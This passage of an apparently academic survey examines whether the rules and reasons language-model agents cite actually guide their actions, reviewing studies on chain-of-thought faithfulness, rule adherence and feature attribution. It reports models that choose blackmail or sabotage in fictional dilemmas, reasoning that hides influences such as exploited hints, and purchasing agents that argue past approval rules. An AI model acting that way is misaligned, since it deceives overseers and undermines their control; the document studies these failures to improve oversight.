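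The more serious difficulty is that a reason attributed to a language model may not explain its later behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance often helpful, but notes that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs and that a description of a situation can easily prompt a model to play a role. An overseer who explains one deletion by the agent's respect for data protection can't assume that the same attribution will predict the next. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who explain a decision often adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they gave, and that systems for explaining AI decisions lack this feature. A designer could partly imitate it by storing the stated reason as a rule that binds the agent from then on.

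### Right actions and fitting responses

Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish right actions from fitting responses, which helps clarify what is missing when an agent does the right thing without acting for the right reason. Suppose you can buy a plane ticket or donate the money to Doctors Without Borders, and donating is right. If you donate because people are dying, your response is also fitting, meaning that it "gets things right". If you donate because most doctors have brown eyes, or because it makes you look good, the action is still right but the response is not fitting.

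Knoks and Slavkovik apply the same scrutiny to "Cake or Death", an early example of ethical reinforcement learning. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them. The policy with the highest expected reward is to ask a companion, then do whichever is ethical. The designers call this policy sensible, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that it is only incidentally moral, since it counts as sensible only because it maximises expected reward.

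Their own account of standard reinforcement learning has trouble preserving the distinction. They call an action right if it belongs to the best policy, and they call choosing it fitting for the same reason. A policy specifies only which action to take in each state, so on this account two agents with identical policies respond equally fittingly, even if one deletes records because consent is missing and the other because of something that always accompanies missing consent. Telling them apart requires knowing what inside each agent led to the deletion.

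Davidson held that the reason for which someone acted must causally explain the action, since a reason that merely makes sense of an action may have played no part in it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this requirement to language models. The paper also considers whether the objective belongs to the model itself, and reports that no existing experiment on deceptive behaviour establishes this, because instructions and training can already account for what the model does. This second condition is stricter than the one we apply to people. A clerk who erases files because a manager said so acts for a reason, even though the objective was the manager's.

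### What depends on the answer

Much of a normative explanation can be true whichever side is right:

| Claim about the deletion | What makes it true | Must the agent have reasons of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| The company had to erase the record | The norms and the facts | No |
| The agent would have kept the record if there had been consent | What the agent does in that situation | No |
| The erasure rule helped to produce the deletion | A causal link from the rule to the deletion, through the agent's program, instructions or training | No |
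| The agent took the unlawful processing as a reason to delete | Such a link, plus whatever else acting for a reason requires | Yes |

The dispute matters most for blame. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions, and Sarma agrees that it stays with people. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes responsibility depend less on the system's capacities, treating normative standing as something people confer within their own practices. Under any of these views, an overseer can still decide whether to restore the record or retrain the agent.

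"The agent deleted the record because of the erasure rule" can express either of the last two claims in the table, and neither follows from the fact that the rule required the deletion. Anyone who gives this explanation therefore needs evidence that the rule made a difference, even if they think that no machine ever has a reason.

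## When a language model cites a rule, did the rule guide it?

Suppose the record-keeping agent runs on a language model and reports, "I deleted this record because the company had no legal ground for processing it." Because a language model is trained on many human justifications, it can write this sentence whether or not the erasure rule influenced the deletion. An agent that decides by explicit principles, by contrast, cites the rules it used to decide.

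An overseer therefore has to check whether the model understood the norms correctly and whether the cited norm affected what it did. A model can pass either check and fail the other. It might misread the contract and act on that misreading, or state the law correctly and delete the record because a manager wanted lower storage costs.

Models that refuse a request rarely cite a rule. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models cited a policy in 6% of refusals and their own inability in 1%. They put most refusals in ethical terms, as if they endorsed the principle themselves. Such explanations are harder to check, because an overseer can look up a policy but not a claim like "this would be harmful".

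### Where the cited rule comes from

The simplest arrangement is to put the rule in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it acts. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies. Before each step, a program looks up the rules that apply and adds them to the prompt. The agent must state its intended action, review the rules, reason about whether the action complies, and then go ahead, change its plan or refer the matter to a person. It also records the rules it consulted and its reasoning.

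A complete record of the rules an agent consulted doesn't show that the agent obeyed them. In one scenario, the agent intends to place an order for $45,000, and a rule requires human approval for orders above $10,000. The agent referred the order to a person in nine of ten runs. Across four scenarios, it decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, but its written records were complete in all 40. In the two runs it got wrong, the agent found the right rules and recognised the problem, then argued for a conclusion that the rules forbade.

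The 38 correct decisions don't show that the cited rules produced them either, since Bandara and colleagues don't report what the agents would have done without the rules. In one scenario the agent only had to retrieve sales data, which it would presumably have done anyway. In the scenario with the large order, the prompt contains both the $10,000 rule and a rule requiring human confirmation for every irreversible action, including purchase orders. If an experimenter removed the $10,000 rule, the agent should still refer the order to a person, even if it had originally reasoned from that rule. A fair test would have to remove each rule separately and then both together.

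Developers can also train a model on a rule, so that the prompt need not contain it. Constitutional AI, an early method, uses a short list of written principles to generate feedback on a model's answers. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of a safety specification and trains it to reason about the relevant parts before it answers. Mittal (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* that a constitution records what the designers put into training, which may differ from what the model learned.

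Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how much reasons matter in such training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It behaved badly in 22% of cases. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%.

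Training on a different set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, lowered the rate to about 1%. This took roughly a twenty-eighth of the text that the temptation examples needed to reach the same rate. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation the assistant gives the user, because the examples contained no private reasoning. Practice in giving good explanations therefore changed what the model did in situations where nobody had asked for one. This is evidence that a model's stated principles and its conduct can be connected, but it concerns averages over many cases and doesn't show that the principle Claude cites for a particular action led to it. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that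 a model trained on documents about the constitution may memorise it without internalising it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the erasure rule appears in this reasoning, the model wrote it before the deletion, so it could have influenced the deletion, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. But the written reasoning may still leave out what most influenced the model.

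### Does the model reason correctly about norms?

A model that explains its actions by obligations has to recognise an obligation when it sees one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this with 445 sentences about duties and 445 about everyday situations that involve no duty. They asked six models whether each sentence expressed an obligation, then asked again after adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". The table gives the share of sentences in which each model saw an obligation:

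| Model | Everyday, without such words | Everyday, with them | Duties, without such words | Duties, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma-9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

The stronger words had a larger effect. On average across the models, "must" turned 86% of the everyday sentences into obligations, and "have to" turned 64%. Negated forms such as "must not" had about the same effect.

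These words influence people too, but much less. Adding them raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90, on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear one). The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", which arguably describes any sentence with "must" in it, but the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence was an obligation, and whether it required compliance in all cases.

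Both kinds of error matter for the record-keeping agent. It might treat a colleague's email saying "we should tidy up the old records" as a duty to delete them. It might also overlook a contract clause that reads "the company keeps all records for six years", because the clause contains no "must". Asking for reasons doesn't necessarily help, since models may justify their verdict by saying that the sentence contains "must". Such an explanation could be faithful, and an overseer would learn from it that the judgment was bad. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the models labelled examples with worked reasoning for each.

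Models do much better with familiar norms in short stories. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and giving up a seat to the elderly. Each norm had six stories, in which somebody follows or breaks it and other people praise, advise, scold or ignore them. The models read the 30 stories as text and saw them as four-panel comic strips. They answered eight questions about each, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

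GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96% of the questions about the text correctly. The models did worse with the comic strips, and all five had trouble with more complex norms, such as punishing bystanders who fail to punish an offender. GPT-4o came first with both text and pictures, but it had produced the stories and the strips, which may have given it an advantage. A more basic limitation is that these norms are common knowledge. A model can recall from its training that people should knock, but it would have to be given a particular company's retention policy.

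Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether agents can work out a norm they have never encountered. A newcomer joins two agents discussing difficult exam questions. The two share their answers with it only if its messages follow a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The study used 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

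Even when it used a version of Claude Sonnet and remembered the last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, although doing so would have improved its exam results. Wynn and colleagues then added a component solely to learn the norm and edit the newcomer's messages to fit. This helped considerably, but the results varied a lot with the type of norm and the model used for the component.

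In the experiment most revealing about explanations, the other agents had personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the norm. In one case the community required only a certain symbol, but the component's written description of the rule also listed a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. Components that were better at following the true norm tended to copy more of the irrelevant habits. Paying attention to which messages the others had ignored reduced the copying but did not stop it.

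Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the others long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in comparable studies copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The agents mostly kept copying, used up their words, and got worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Performance on both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for the component until then.

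An agent that learned a company's practice from examples could cite rules that don't exist. If one employee happens to delete records on Fridays, the agent might explain a deletion by citing a policy of deleting records on Fridays. The explanation would be sincere in that the agent did act on this rule. When an agent cites a rule it learned from examples, an overseer should ask where the rule is written down or who enforces it.

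### Do models keep to the rules they state?

A cheap way to test whether a stated rule guides a model is to see whether the model's behaviour fits the rule. Mittal asked four models to describe their own safety rules for 45 categories of harmful request. The questions covered when they refuse, when they make exceptions, and whether a fictional or professional setting changes anything. Another program sorted the rules into absolute refusals, refusals with stated conditions, and rules that also depend on how the request is framed. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations and calculated how often each model did what its own rule predicted:

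| Model | Categories with a claimed absolute refusal | Behaviour that fitted the stated rule | Harmful requests refused | The same requests refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 55% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 29% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 25% | 56% | 19% |

In most violations, a model had claimed it would always refuse and then complied. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, claimed an absolute rule against helping with religious proselytising, but none of its scored answers fitted it. The models also described very different rules. All four gave the same type of rule for only five of the 45 categories.

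If a model that claims to refuse every such request goes on to fulfil one, the rule did not guide that answer. Answers that match the rule are weaker evidence that it guided them, because a model can refuse the right requests for some other reason. The figures are also less reliable than they appear. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories for which the model gave no usable rule. A reply with real content counted as compliance unless it contained one of 48 refusal phrases, so a refusal worded differently could count as a violation. The model that sorted the rules and judged unclear replies was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them.

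These scores are also limited evidence because a model that describes its rules poorly in general might still cite the correct one for a specific deletion. People are often wrong about their own habits but right about why they did a particular thing. Testing whether this is true of a model requires changing something about the particular case.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

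In the usual experiment, a model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this method to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. These included statements that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that somebody had found it in the answer key through unauthorised access.

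The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which served as the main judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. A second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models, put the figure at 82.6%. Rounded to whole percentages, the rates for each model were:

| Model | Hint acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint acknowledged, second method |
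|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

A model's size did little to predict how often it acknowledged a hint. Much of the disagreement between the methods is over what counts as acknowledgement. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. For hints that cite a professor, the keyword search gives a rate of 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gives 53.9%. The stricter standard is the right one for explanations, since an agent that mentions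 the erasure rule in passing has not said that it deleted the record because of that rule.

Earlier results were much worse. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's experiment, probably because the hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, or the model had changed. Because the rate depends on the test as well as the model, a single percentage is not a fixed property of the model.

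In their reasoning texts, models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but their supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Part of this difference may be noise. Only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers changed when the model was given its supposed earlier answer, and some of those may have changed merely because the prompt was different, so there was no influence to acknowledge. But the professor's opinion changed over 2,000 answers and also had a low acknowledgement rate. Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking. If that holds for agents at work, their explanations are likely to leave out the influence of a manager's known preference.

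Whether a model acknowledges an influence may also depend on how respectable the influence looks. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Training can also widen the gap between what influences a model and what it reports. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

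Models disclose much less in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, but they may simply give short answers because they were asked to pick one of four options. Either way, an overseer who sees only the final explanation will miss influences that the reasoning text would have revealed.

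All these experiments used exam questions, so their rates don't tell us how often a model that cites a rule was guided by it. The method carries over easily, however. One could give the record-keeping agent the same case several times and change one thing each time:

- **The fact:** put a valid consent on file. If the agent still deletes the record, the lack of consent did not make the difference.
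- **The rule:** remove the erasure rule from the prompt. If the agent still deletes the record, it may have learned the rule in training or may be acting on something else.
- **An outside influence:** add a note that the manager would like to save storage space. If the agent now deletes a record that it would otherwise have kept, and cites only data-protection law, the explanation is unfaithful.

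Each version needs several runs, because a language model can decide the same case differently from one run to the next. The test is hardest to interpret when the rule came from training, because a rule is harder to remove from a trained model than from a prompt.

### Letting a solver derive the verdict

Another remedy is to give the language model a smaller job. It translates the case into formal norms and facts, and a separate program works out what follows. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, built such a system for checking explanations. It starts with some premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them, and proceeds as follows:

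1. A language model translates all three into a chosen logic.
2. A program checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the language model learns which step failed, revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

They tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on 103 cases, 47 of them typical of medical ethics. The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic called KD, produced a provable explanation in 77.67% of cases. Ordinary first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation, led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer proofs.

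One case shows what the proof does and doesn't establish. A patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The original explanation is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but this patient isn't competent to decide, so only the reason to treat remains. The prover could not derive "you ought to give this treatment" from this. With KD, GPT-4o then added a statement that you ought to give the treatment when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut.

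That statement makes the argument valid, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. A doctor who doubted that the treatment was obligatory would doubt the new premise for the same reason. The prover guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises and usefully exposes the missing assumption, but it can't establish whether that assumption is true. The process also starts with the conclusion and revises the explanation until it supports that conclusion. If an agent had already deleted a record, the same process might find a valid argument for the deletion that played no part in the agent's decision.

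KD, the logic with the best score, is a poor choice for the deletion. It is the standard deontic logic in which Benzmüller and Parent derived a contradiction from the data-protection scenario, so a faithful translation into KD would probably fail the consistency check. Farjami and colleagues also tested a logic by Carmo and Jones that distinguishes what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen after a breach. This logic fits the deletion better, but the models made more syntax errors with it.

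An explanation is faithful only if the solver's verdict controls the action, as it does in Springdrift (Brady, 2026), a system for long-running agents. A scorer, which often relies on a language model, first estimates how far a planned action departs from what the operator wants. If the score is low, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system turns the concerns into propositions and compares them with the agent's fixed commitments. Each proposition has one of 14 levels, such as legal, professional or operational. It also has a strength (required, ought or indifferent) and is marked as possible or impossible.

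Six rules then settle each conflict. They discard impossible and indifferent propositions, for instance, and favour a higher level over a lower one. Eight further rules turn the results into a verdict that allows the action, sends it back for revision or prohibits it. These steps don't use a language model, and the system records every rule it used. Brady tested all 7,056 ordered pairs of the 84 possible propositions. Every pair produced a result, repeated runs gave the same results, and strengthening a proposition never weakened its position.

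This removes some of the errors described above. The same propositions always lead to the same verdict, and the agent can't use an argument to get around a rule as the purchasing agents did. When the system blocks an action because of a conflict, the recorded rules caused the block. But one of the eight rules prohibits any action with a high enough score, regardless of the norms, so some refusals depend only on the score. And when an action goes ahead, the record explains only why the system allowed it, much as a shield does for a reinforcement learning agent.

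A fully written-out calculus still needs checking. In one of Brady's worked examples, the agent may not send a client an unreviewed report, because a legal commitment outranks the request. In another, the agent may research EU regulation for an internal briefing, although the same legal commitment also outranks that request. Brady explains the second verdict by saying that the rule applies only when a request overrides a commitment, but no request does so in the first example either. Brady reports that all the verdict rules worked correctly in testing, so the mistake may be only in the description. Still, an overseer could not reproduce both verdicts from the published rules.

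Most of the remaining errors arise in the translation, before any solver starts. The language model can leave out a norm, get a fact wrong or put a duty at the wrong level. The bias that Park and colleagues found can also enter here. For KD, the system of Farjami and colleagues turns words such as "must", "may" and "ought" into obligations and permissions. "We should tidy up the old records" could therefore become a formal duty, and the solver would reason correctly from a norm that nobody had set.

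A translation can also lose what the target language can't express. Springdrift's propositions have no conditions, so they can't express that the contract requires the company to keep data only if the processing was lawful. If the language model entered the contract as a professional duty and the erasure rule as a legal one, the calculus would rank erasure higher. The agent would rightly delete the record, and the log would accurately show that one duty had outranked another. But the customer would get the wrong explanation, because the contract's duty never applied.

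## How do normative explanations compare with causal and feature-based ones?

Most methods of explainable AI don't mention norms. They explain a decision by the inputs that contributed to it, by a change in the inputs that would have altered it, or by the process inside the system. The table shows how each might explain the deletion of the customer's record, next to an explanation by norms:

| Method | Why did the agent delete the record? | What would make this false |
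|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Unlawful processing added 0.75 to the deletion score, and the active contract took off 0.15 | The agent's scores give different contributions |
| Counterfactual | If the processing had been lawful, the agent would have kept the record | The agent deletes lawfully processed records too |
| Internal mechanism | A signal for missing consent triggered the delete command | Blocking the signal doesn't prevent the deletion |
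| Norms | The company must erase unlawfully processed data, and the contract covers only lawfully processed data | The company had a legal ground, or the law is different |

An overseer can check the explanation by norms without access to the agent, and can check the other three without knowing the law. An accurate account of the agent's behaviour may therefore describe an illegal deletion, and a sound legal argument may not have influenced the agent.

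### Dividing a score among the facts

The numbers in the first row are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution. To see how they work, suppose the agent gives each record a deletion score and deletes those that score above 0.5. These scores are illustrative and don't come from a real system:

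| Facts about the record | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Neither unlawful processing nor an active contract | 0.1 |
| Unlawful processing alone | 0.9 |
| Active contract alone | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.7 |

The customer's record has both facts, which together raise the score by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7. To divide this between them, one adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each changes the score:

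- If unlawful processing comes first, it adds 0.8 (from 0.1 to 0.9), and the contract then takes off 0.2 (from 0.9 to 0.7).
- If the contract comes first, it takes off 0.1 (from 0.1 to 0.0), and unlawful processing then adds 0.7 (from 0.0 to 0.7).

The Shapley value of a fact is its average over the orders. For unlawful processing this is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, and for the contract it is (−0.2 − 0.1)/2 = −0.15. In general, if F is the set of all the facts and v(S) is the score given only the facts in S, the value of fact i is

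φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature. They prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the starting value and the numbers add up to the output; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that feature's number does not fall.

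However, we first have to decide what score the agent would give if a fact were missing. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several ways of doing this, which give different values for the same model. The example above replaces a missing fact with its opposite. We could instead average over the company's other records. If half of them involve unlawful processing and, independently, half involve an active contract, the starting value is 0.425 and the contributions shrink to about 0.36 and −0.09, even though the agent is the same.

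### What the numbers leave out

A contribution of 0.75 doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to use the fact. This matters more when the fact is less clearly acceptable to use than unlawful processing. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give a simplified example in which a model rates a loan applicant as a good credit risk. Positive numbers count towards a bad rating. The amount she wants to borrow contributes 0.13, her age −0.12, and her being a woman −0.03. Cedro and Martens argue that people understand such lists better as connected stories, and they rewrite this one as a paragraph. The paragraph is easier to read, but it mentions her sex as one more favourable factor. It doesn't address whether a lender may consider sex, though a man with the same application might have reason to complain.

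The scores also don't show why unlawful processing prevailed over the contract. Its contribution was larger, but that only restates the result. An agent that treats the contract as never triggered and one that treats it as overridden could produce the same four scores.

Even the minus sign can mislead. Suppose the agent ignored the contract whenever the processing was unlawful, as the norms require, so that a record with both facts scored 0.9. The contract would still get a contribution of −0.05, because the average includes the case of lawful processing, where the contract lowers the score. A customer would naturally think the contract had counted against this deletion, when it had made no difference.

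*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that feature contributions don't automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. A list of norms leaves out two other things the paper says people may need from an explanation: a way to have the result corrected or reviewed, and the name of whoever approved the decision and supervises it.

### What would have changed the decision

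Counterfactual explanations come closer to what a customer can use. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of somebody who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Such an explanation states what the result would have been if certain inputs had been different, ideally by as little as possible, and everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without requiring the company to reveal how its system works internally.

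With the illustrative scores, lawful processing would have lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.0, so the agent would have kept the record. Ending the contract would have raised the score to 0.9, which would not have changed the decision. The customer now knows which fact to dispute, and needs no further explanation if there was a signed consent form after all.

If the fact is correct, the customer may want to dispute whether it should matter. The counterfactual doesn't help with this, because "if your income had been higher" and "if you had lived in another district" have the same form, even though a bank may have good reason to consider income and no right to consider district.

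The explanation is also easy to confuse with the contrastive explanations that Rotolo and Sartor, and Ciabattoni and colleagues, derive from norms. Those identify what would have removed the duty, whereas Wachter and colleagues' explanation identifies what would have changed the system's output. Suppose again that the customer has also asked for erasure under a separate rule, and that the agent ignores such requests. If a valid consent had been on file, the agent would have kept the record even though the company still had to erase it. An overseer who confused the two counterfactuals would miss the agent's failure to act on the request.

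### How the agent reached the decision

An explanation of a model's internal mechanism traces the steps between input and output. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, give the example of a model that refuses loans to applicants unless it counts them as continuously employed, meaning that they have a job and have taken no career breaks. For an applicant who took parental leave, feature attribution would show that career breaks counted against them. An explanation of the mechanism would also show that the model treats parental leave as a gap in employment, which the applicant can object to as biased. Leofante and colleagues consider this a stronger ground for contesting the decision than the feature alone.

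A rule found inside a model describes the model's behaviour, but it is easily mistaken for a norm. "No continuous employment, no loan" would accurately describe this model even if the law forbade lenders from applying that rule. The applicant's objection relies on a different rule, that lenders shouldn't penalise parental leave, which the model doesn't contain.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that all of explainable AI is about causes. The paper sorts the field into six questions: two about the data, two about how the model works, and two about particular decisions (why the model made this one, and why it would have differed for another input). Karimi proves that knowing the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six completely and accurately. The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because it defines a complete and accurate answer as one that matches the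 true causal model, and assumes that any two candidate models differ in their answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi defends the result as describing a target for practical methods to approximate, which seems fair.

None of the six questions is about whether a decision was allowed. A complete causal model of the record-keeping agent would predict what it does with every possible record, and could include the effect of putting the erasure rule in its prompt, but it wouldn't settle whether the rule applies to this customer. Knoks and Slavkovik hold that describing an AI agent as moral or ethical has to rest on moral categories, such as right action, which are not among the variables of a causal model. Karimi's thesis is therefore plausible for explanations of behaviour but doesn't extend to justifications.

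### A valid reason that the agent ignored

The opposite failure is just as serious. Suppose the company once bought a marketing list for a single district without anybody's consent, so almost all its unlawfully processed records have postcodes there. An agent trained on past deletions might learn to delete records from that district. When it deletes our customer's record, the normative explanation is valid, but the agent would also delete the record of a neighbour who had consented, and would keep unlawfully processed data from anywhere else.

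Legal analysis will not uncover this, because the legal argument contains no mistake. Attribution may not uncover it either. Suppose the agent gives a score of 0.9 to records from the district and 0.1 to all others, half the records come from the district, and exactly those lack consent. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a missing fact as the average over records that share the known facts, so learning that consent is missing raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, and so does learning the postcode. Each gets a contribution of 0.2, though the agent never looks at the consent field. (In practice, programs often assume that the features are independent, which would correctly give the consent field zero.) *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) therefore treats attributions based on association as hints to investigate, at best, and requires stronger claims to have evidence of what changes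 when somebody manipulates an input.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) showed that a network can reach the right legal result without learning the law. The study used an invented welfare benefit for elderly people who visit their spouse in hospital, with six conditions, including ones about age and distance from the hospital. Small neural networks trained on 2,400 cases classified about 99% of new cases correctly. But when the applicant met every condition except possibly the one about age, the networks were right only 50% to 53% of the time. They did no better with the condition about distance.

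The networks could ignore two of the conditions and still identify nearly every ineligible applicant, because those in the training data failed about four conditions on average. For an applicant who is too young and is not the patient's spouse, "You are below pensionable age" would be a legally correct explanation of the refusal. But a network that had learned only the spouse condition would have refused the benefit at any age.

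The result was similar for real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person must repair damage only if several conditions hold, including that the wrongful act is imputable to them. Networks trained on 500 cases again reached about 99% accuracy. But Steging and colleagues report that when imputability was the only condition that failed, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty to repair the damage in 87.5% of cases.

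### Using norms to choose the tests

Steging and colleagues could find these faults because they knew which conditions the networks should have learned. They recommend checking a system's overall accuracy first, then having experts design test cases for one condition at a time. This is the natural way to combine the two kinds of explanation, because the norms determine which facts should matter and the tests check whether the system's decisions depend on them.

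The experiments with hints and language models also change one thing at a time, but with norms we can predict which changes should leave the decision the same. In the deletion case, the record should be kept if the processing was lawful, and changing the postcode should make no difference. To separate the effect of the postcode from that of the lack of consent, the test set must include combinations that are rare in the company's files, such as customers from the district who did consent.

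The contract should make no difference either, as long as the processing was unlawful. Yet in the illustrative example it lowers the score of such records from 0.9 to 0.7. The agent still deletes this record, so testing only its decisions would reveal no fault. But a second contract with the same effect would lower the score to 0.5, and the agent would then keep data that the company must erase. Without the norms, one would have no reason to think the drop from 0.9 to 0.7 was wrong, and might even see it as sensible respect for a contract.

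Changing one fact at a time has the same problem as removing one of two overlapping rules from the purchasing agents' prompt, because the one left in place can produce the same action. If the agent deletes any record that lacks consent or comes from the district, and our customer's record meets both conditions, the effect shows only when both facts are changed together. Shapley values handle this case better. If the score is 1 when at least one of the facts holds and 0 otherwise, whichever fact is added first gets all the credit, so each fact averages 0.5 over the two possible orders.

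Developers can also use test results to repair a system. When Steging and colleagues retrained their networks on data in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, accuracy on the age and distance tests rose to about 86% for the simplest network. With 50,000 training cases it rose to between 97% and 99%.

Passing such tests shows that an agent responds to the right facts, but not that it follows the norm. The agent from the first section that deletes records to please an auditor might pass them all if auditors object to exactly the records that the law requires it to erase. A test in which the auditor's objections differ from the law's requirements would distinguish this agent from one that follows the law, and evidence about its internal mechanism might too. If the experts have misread the law, an agent that shares their mistake will pass the tests.

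### Argumentation without norms

The word "argumentation" causes some confusion here, since researchers also use argumentation frameworks to explain classifiers and neural networks. These frameworks typically include support as well as attack, and give each argument a numerical strength. What the arguments stand for varies:

- **Features:** *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) observes that SHAP's numbers already amount to weighted evidence for and against an output.
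- **Neurons:** *ILLC* (2025) describes methods that treat the hidden nodes of a network as arguments. A connection with a positive weight counts as support and one with a negative weight as attack.
- **Training examples:** Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, classify images by letting labelled images argue for their own label. An image supports others with the same label and attacks those with a different one, and a new image attacks the ones that are irrelevant to it.
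- **Medical evidence:** Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, link symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. In their invented case, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator with 0.31.

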